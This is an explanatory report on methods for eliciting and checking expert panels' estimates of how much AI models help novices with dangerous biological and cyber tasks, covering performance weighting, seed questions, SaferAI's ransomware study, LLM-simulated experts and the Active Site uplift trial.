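If the three panelists' best guesses about a dangerous task are 10%, 16% and 40%, a simple average is 22%, while the weighted average is about 13%. (The full method would combine their distributions rather than their best guesses.)

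### How well performance weights work

Organisers can rarely check a panel's answers to the real questions, so researchers test the weights on the seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and scored the results on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights performed better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts and found that performance weights performed better in 42.

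Performance weights won those comparisons on the product of calibration and information, because they produced narrower distributions. Their average calibration score was lower (0.43) than that of equal weights (0.54). Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss given the extra precision. Equal weights may sometimes be safer in risk modelling, where an overconfident range can be worse than a wide one.

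Both analyses come from the method's advocates, and other researchers have found weaker results. Colson and Cooke describe an early test by Clemen in which performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded their analysis to 40.

These critics removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Colson and Cooke argue that this procedure is biased against performance weights. If two experts put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, and a coin lands heads five times and tails five times, the experts deserve equal weight. But removing one tail makes the first expert's record look four times as good as the second's, so the weighted forecast gives the missing toss only a 32% chance of tails. Likewise, removing a head gives the missing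 toss only a 32% chance of heads. The objection is sound, but it does not show how large an advantage performance weights would have had in a fairer test.

Bolger and Rowe, two other critics, doubt that anyone can measure stable differences between experts well enough to base weights on them. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel. If differences between experts were only noise, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. The real panel's average calibration score exceeded 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Some experts are therefore better than others at judging uncertainty, at least on questions of one type in one sitting.

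In Hanea and colleagues' forecasting tournament, weighting improved one group's forecasts slightly, but not significantly. The group consisted of the previous year's best performers, so there may have been little room for improvement.

In the same studies, about three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Without seed questions, an organiser will not know whether anyone on the panel would reach that threshold. This is a stronger reason to use seed questions than weighting the experts' estimates.

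### Seed questions about novices

Cooke's method takes seed questions from the experts' own field, which could easily mislead the organiser of an uplift panel. The panellists may be virologists, but they are predicting what novices can do. Seed questions about virology would give the most weight to the people who know the most virology, who made the largest errors in the Active Site forecasts.

| Rewards knowledge of the subject | Tests judgment of novices |
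|---|---|
| How many software vulnerabilities did a public database add last year? | Of 40 computing students given six hours and a search engine, how many solved this practice puzzle? |
| What share of laboratories reported contaminated cell cultures in a survey? | Of 60 first-year biology students working from a written protocol, how many had living cells after two weeks? |
| How many tasks on this benchmark can the named model solve? | Of 50 beginners who used the named model on this exercise, how many finished? |

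Seed questions could come from the records of teaching laboratories, coding courses and hacking competitions, or from pilot studies for uplift trials, which researchers often leave unpublished. Cooke and colleagues note that an experiment nobody can run often resembles one that somebody has already done. The studies that Colson and Cooke analysed used between 7 and 17 seed questions, and ten would be a reasonable target for an uplift panel. At least half should involve novices using AI, because an expert who judges beginners well may still misjudge how much a model helps them.

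It is best to ask about the particular group that attempted the task, as in the right-hand column, because the answer is then an exact count rather than an uncertain estimate of a wider success rate. The questions should also come from several different studies. Ten steps from the Active Site trial would involve the same novices in the same laboratory, so a panelist who misjudged those novices would be wrong on all ten for the same reason. The calibration score is calculated as if the ten answers were independent, so it would overstate how much information they provide.

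Weighting panelists cannot correct an error they all share. If everyone had Panelist C's record, the formula would still divide 100% of the weight among them. But the organiser would see that the true rates fell below nearly everyone's range, which is direct evidence of a shared error. The organiser should then recruit different people or show the panel more data, and withhold the estimate until one of these has worked.

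### SaferAI's ransomware study

SaferAI applied IDEA on a larger scale in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The study models nine kinds of cyberattack, but human experts estimated the effect of AI on only one, a ransomware attack on a small company. Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

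The model of the attack had ten factors, including the number of attackers, the chance of getting through each step and the damage done. For each factor, the experts considered five levels of AI capability, defined by the hardest task an AI could complete on one of two benchmarks. Each expert therefore made about 50 estimates, giving a best guess, bounds, a confidence level and a reason for each. They made the estimates alone, discussed the results in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and then made the estimates again.

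This is a heavy load, since Hemming and colleagues suggest no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. Experts seem to have given some answers little thought. One gave the same estimate for all five levels of capability, and another's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Fatigue might explain either answer, though that explanation is not in the paper.

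The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, much as the two groups' estimates had diverged in SaferAI's earlier pilot. Probability estimates may have varied less because they cannot exceed 100%.

The researchers also checked whether experts knew when their estimates were far from the group's. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of the expert's best guesses from the group's average. A high correlation means the expert gave wider ranges when further from the group. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts did this and others hardly did.

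A panelist whose estimates correlate poorly with the rest of the panel's may still be right. If 10% of novices can do a task and nine panelists estimate about 30%, a tenth who confidently estimates 10% will look like an outlier despite being correct. The paper acknowledges that all the experts might be far from the truth, and its design could not reveal this.

SaferAI combined the answers by drawing from each expert's distributions equally often. Each draw took every factor from a single expert, which is a good choice because it lets that person's optimism or pessimism carry through the whole calculation. Mixing factors from different experts would have partly cancelled their errors and made the final range too narrow. The researchers advise against using the exact results for decisions.

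### Language models as panelists

Nine risk models require thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers can provide. Murray and colleagues, in SaferAI's companion paper on method, also note that few people are experts in both AI and the relevant risk. For the cyber study, SaferAI therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Each simulated expert received the baseline figures, broke the benchmark task into steps and gave an estimate with a range. A second round did not noticeably improve the answers in early tests, so the researchers used only one.

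On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded when the researchers calculated total risk, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts sometimes expected less uplift from a more capable AI, which makes little sense when that AI can do everything the less capable one can.

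The model's agreement with the human experts on probabilities doesn't show that either was accurate, because nobody knows the true values. If the humans overrated what attackers could do, the model's similar probabilities were wrong too. Both sets of answers also started from the same baseline figures, which would tend to keep them close. The disagreement about quantities doesn't show that the humans were right, either.

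The five simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but we can infer little from this because they were all the same model given different descriptions. Anything that model misunderstands about attackers is likely to affect all five answers. Most of their error may therefore belong in b in the formula for the error of an average, and adding more simulated experts cannot reduce b.

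An organiser who wants to use a language model on an uplift panel should give it the same seed questions about novices as the human panellists. A model trained on thousands of beginners' questions might judge novices better than a senior specialist, or it might have learned the specialists' assumptions from their writing. The seed questions need unpublished answers, because a model may have learned the results of published trials during training and would then score well even if it could not judge novices.

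## Checking an estimate, and deciding when a trial is needed

When someone has measured how often novices succeed without AI, an organiser can use that rate to correct a panel's estimate of how often they would succeed with AI. The forecasts for the Active Site trial can illustrate this method, because the trial measured both rates and so lets us see how much error remains after the correction.

### Correcting the baseline

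The median forecast in the survey by Parry and colleagues was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The measured rate without AI was 6.6%. The correction moves both forecasts by the same amount on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps the result between 0% and 100%:

1. A rate of 12% has log-odds of ln(0.12/0.88) = −1.99, and 6.6% has log-odds of −2.65, so the baseline forecast was 0.66 too high.
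2. A rate of 27% has log-odds of −0.99. Subtracting 0.66 gives −1.65.
3. Converting back gives 1/(1 + e^1.65) = 0.16, or 16%.

The shift leaves the forecast odds ratio (the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it) unchanged. It therefore assumes that the forecasters misjudged the novices' odds without AI but were right about how much AI multiplies those odds.

| | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI | Odds ratio | Corrected forecast with AI |
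|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.7 | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 2.2 | 13% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.6 | 10% |

The measured rate with AI was 5.2%, with a 95% interval from 2.0% to 12.6%. All three corrected forecasts are still 5 to 11 percentage points too high, and the remaining error is in the estimate of how much AI helps. The correction lowers the virologists' forecast by 30 points, making it the closest of the three and the only one inside the interval.

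However, the virologists' improvement depends on the form of the correction. An organiser could instead keep the forecast ratio of success rates, or the forecast difference in percentage points. If the panel had bunched its estimates towards the middle of the scale, it would make more sense to stretch them by multiplying both log-odds by the number that makes the baseline correct.

| Correction | All forecasters | Superforecasters | Virologists |
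|---|---|---|---|
| Same shift in log-odds | 16% | 13% | 10% |
| Same ratio of success rates | 15% | 13% | 9% |
| Same difference in points | 22% | 15% | 17% |
| Stretched log-odds | 21% | 14% | 22% |

The superforecasters' corrected figure hardly varies because their baseline was nearly right. The virologists' corrected figure ranges from 9% to 22%, depending on what we assume made their baseline wrong, and nobody knows the actual reason. An organiser should therefore trust a corrected estimate less when it needed a larger correction.

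The measured baseline is also uncertain, because it rests on five people. Its 95% interval runs from 2.8% to 14.5%, and if the true rate for such novices were anywhere in that range, the first correction would put the full sample's forecast between 7% and 32%. The odds ratio is no easier to test than the ratio of success rates, because its measured interval, roughly 0.2 to 3.0, includes all three forecasts. These figures are group medians, and an organiser who has each panelist's pair of estimates should correct every pair before taking a median.

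### The case for regular trials

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in an essay for METR that AI safety needs many more trials like it. Developers used to rule out some risks by showing that their models scored below experts on biology benchmarks. They could no longer make that argument after OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score doesn't show that a novice could use the model to do the work, so trials with novices are needed to find out.

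The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but models now beat most benchmarks within months. After that, a benchmark can no longer show that a model is worse than experts. Righetti considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial took a team of four more than a year.

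Trials also take too long to inform most releases. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do, and using those tests on each model in between. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, a continuous trial could keep recruiting participants as new models appeared.

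This plan works only if a developer can act on bad news after release. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded. Righetti accepts that the plan also fails if the risk between trials is intolerably high.

Regular trials could check expert panels in addition to benchmarks, for little extra money. The organiser would only need to collect forecasts before each result is known, as Active Site did. Each trial would provide several questions with known answers, and after a few years we could tell whether panels keep making the same mistakes.

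But the $1.9 million trial was too small to answer its main question reliably. A trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with a one-sided test like the team's. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new causal claims, which would raise the number to about 600. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. But testing models separately means either recruiting more people or having fewer in each group.

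Researchers can get more information from the same number of participants by measuring progress during a task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording success at several key points and documenting how participants use the AI. It argues that regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. These records are useful for finding out where AI helps, and researchers could also check a panel's estimates for single steps against them, but a risk model still needs the rate at which people finish the whole task.

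### What a trial cannot cover

Some attackers in risk models will never take part in a trial. SaferAI's cyber study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, ranks attackers from amateurs to the most capable state institutions. Researchers can recruit students to stand in for the amateurs, but they have no good stand-in for a state's hacking unit. They also can't run a trial of an AI model that does not exist yet.

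SaferAI ties the experts' estimates to benchmark scores, so anyone can look up a new model's score and get an estimate without convening another panel. The estimates also cover scores that no model has reached, which gives developers time to prepare. Righetti thinks they need that time, because recent safeguards against chemical and biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build.

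The approach works only if a given benchmark score indicates the same amount of help for future models as it did when the experts answered, but two models with equal scores may differ in how much they help a person. The estimates also stop being informative once models solve every task in the benchmark, because a much stronger model would get the same score.

An estimate is no more likely to be accurate because a panel is the only way to get it. Seed questions about students can reveal panelists who overrate beginners, but good answers would not prove that the panelists understand criminals.

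### How good a yardstick is a trial?

Scoring a panel against a trial assumes that the trial measured what the panel was asked about. Trial results vary widely, as a table compiled by Gupta and colleagues shows. In 2024, a randomised exercise with 15 teams found no significant uplift, and OpenAI found at most a mild effect among 50 experts and 50 students. A later controlled trial found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic found no evidence of uplift in a laboratory study with eight people. The fourfold figure from Zhang and colleagues is for tasks done entirely at a computer. Because the models, tasks and outcome measures all differ, the same panel could appear to underestimate uplift when compared with one trial and overestimate it when compared with another.

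A common objection to the Active Site trial is that the participants used AI poorly. They had four hours of training, and their use of the models over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of struggling cells is an obvious thing to show a model. That figure may be too high, because the researchers could count uploads only to the OpenAI and Google models, and Claude accounted for about a quarter of all use.

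Hong and colleagues also found that heavier users were not significantly more likely to keep their cells alive, which seems to count against the objection. But the interval for this comparison was wide, and people who are stuck may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, most of the specialists interviewed for it thought participants should have AI training or experience when a study is meant to measure the most a model can do. The Active Site result is a fairer test of forecasts about ordinary novices than of forecasts about people who are good at using AI.

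The models also changed during the study. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, and the trial ended on 22 August. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the model version. Letting participants switch to new models is closer to how people behave, but the result then applies to a mixture of models.

More important, the models have changed since. SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also handled badly written prompts much worse.

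The reanalysis suggests that bad advice, as well as poor manual skill, held back the LLM group in assembling DNA. Of the 60 people in the group who requested materials, the original paper counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. But many had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. If a better model had led all 60 to do so and the same share had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the group would have finished, a rate of 32% instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who avoided the models' mistakes may have been more able than the rest.

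So the trial is an unreliable guide to what novices could do with current models. It is still a sound test of the forecasters, because they were predicting results with 2025 models. An organiser can therefore keep using those forecasts for years when choosing panelists.

Other features of the trial could make its success rates higher or lower than those of real attempts. Participants worked in a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, which made success easier. But they were not allowed to study the subject outside sessions or ask anyone for help, as a determined person would. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the team lowered the threshold for producing a virus to a fifth of its original level. With the original threshold, the same number of people or fewer would have succeeded, so the forecasts would have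 been too high by at least as much.

A third objection is that novices may be the wrong people to study. Someone with partial training may need help with only one or two obstacles, and can judge a model's advice better than a beginner. Such people could benefit from a better model long before novices do, in which case a trial would find novice uplift too late. But novices far outnumber specialists, so even a small chance of success among novices could matter. SaferAI's cyber models, which rely mostly on estimates from simulated experts, show no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more.

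Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert uplift now, while acknowledging that they will be harder. Experts are difficult to recruit and vary greatly in skill, and success is hard to define when the work is new research. Researchers could handle the variation in skill by having each expert do similar tasks with and without AI, in random order, and comparing that person's results. Panels may not predict expert uplift any better than novice uplift, even though the panelists would be judging people like themselves, because the forecasts about experienced software developers were wrong by nearly 60 points.

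### When a trial is worth running

A trial is worth running if its result could change a decision. Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards if AI raises novices' success rate by at least 5 percentage points. If a panel's plausible range is 25 to 40 points, the developer can add the safeguards without waiting for a trial. If the range is 1 to 12 points, the true increase could be above or below the threshold, so a trial could change the decision.

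The range should allow for how wrong panels have been. In the Active Site forecasts, the group medians overstated the difference by 9 to 21 points. With errors that large, an estimate of 12 points would be compatible with no uplift. Panels could also underestimate uplift, so an estimate of 1 point is weak evidence that uplift is below 5 points.

The developer must also check that the trial would be large enough to answer the question. The Active Site trial found no benefit, but the interval for the measured difference ran from −9.9 to +6.9 points, so it could not rule out a 5-point rise. With 350 people per group and similar success rates, the interval would extend about 4 points either side of the result, which would be narrow enough to rule out a 5-point rise if the true effect were close to zero.

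If safeguards impose little burden and the developer can remove them later, adding them is often better than spending a year finding out whether they are needed. The case for a trial is stronger when safeguards would block a lot of useful work or when a release cannot be reversed. The trial has to come before an open-weight release.

Tests that are cheaper than a trial can sometimes reduce the uncertainty in an estimate. The transcripts from the Active Site trial contain thousands of questions that novices asked. A developer could put those questions to a new model and have specialists check the answers, which they can do from their own knowledge without having to imagine a novice. If the model still gives the advice that misled novices in 2025, there is less reason to expect more uplift on that step. If the advice is now correct, the panel needs to reconsider its estimate, and the case for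 a new trial is stronger.

Another option is to measure only the baseline, which requires no access to unreleased models. The result goes out of date slowly, so several panels can use it. It would cost more than half as much as a full trial, because recruitment, laboratory space and staff make up much of the expense. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes standardised task libraries as one solution that practitioners are developing for tasks that people do repeatedly. If different teams used the same tasks, a baseline measured once could serve many studies.

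### Reading a published estimate

Most people who use a panel's estimate had no part in producing it. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what an AI safety evaluation actually measured and what claims that supports. A panel always measures people's opinions, so the reader needs to know whose opinions they were and how the organiser obtained them.

| What to check | Sign of trouble |
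|---|---|
| Who judged | Everyone is a specialist in the task, or one overall figure hides a disagreement between groups |
| Which novice | The description gives no training, time, money or equipment |
| Which baseline | The estimate gives uplift without both success rates, or the organiser supplied a baseline with no source |
| What data the panel saw | The final estimates are close to a figure the panelists were shown, and their first estimates are missing |
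| How the spread was reported | The range covers only the panelists' best guesses, or there is no range |
| Whether anyone scored the panel | The publication cites seniority or agreement instead of results on questions with known answers |

A reader can correct some of these faults. If the panel gave both success rates and someone has since measured the baseline, the correction at the start of this section shows roughly how much to adjust the estimate. If the publication lists individual answers, a reader can separate the specialists from the rest. But if the panel's question didn't define "novice", a reader can't correct the estimate, because the panelists may have been answering different questions.

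The checks also apply to estimates less closely tied to a single task. In the biosecurity survey reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert expected certain AI capabilities to raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. The panel does well on the first check because it included both specialists and generalist forecasters, and the estimate includes the risk both with and without those capabilities.

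The second check shows that the estimate covers an epidemic with any human cause. It combines novices, trained attackers and accidents, so a reader can't tell how much of the increase comes from novices. The 0.3% baseline is also a judgment, and if the experts multiplied it to get the higher figure, any error in it would carry over. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same survey, the experts' estimates fell back close to the baseline when they assumed measures such as safeguards on models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so quoting the 1.5% without mentioning this would mislead.

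The risk estimate is almost impossible to check against events. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97%. At 1.5% a year, it would be 86%, so ten years without one would do very little to show which figure was right. But the same panel's forecasts of when AI would gain the capabilities could be checked within months. Most of its members had predicted that at least one capability would arrive years later than it did.
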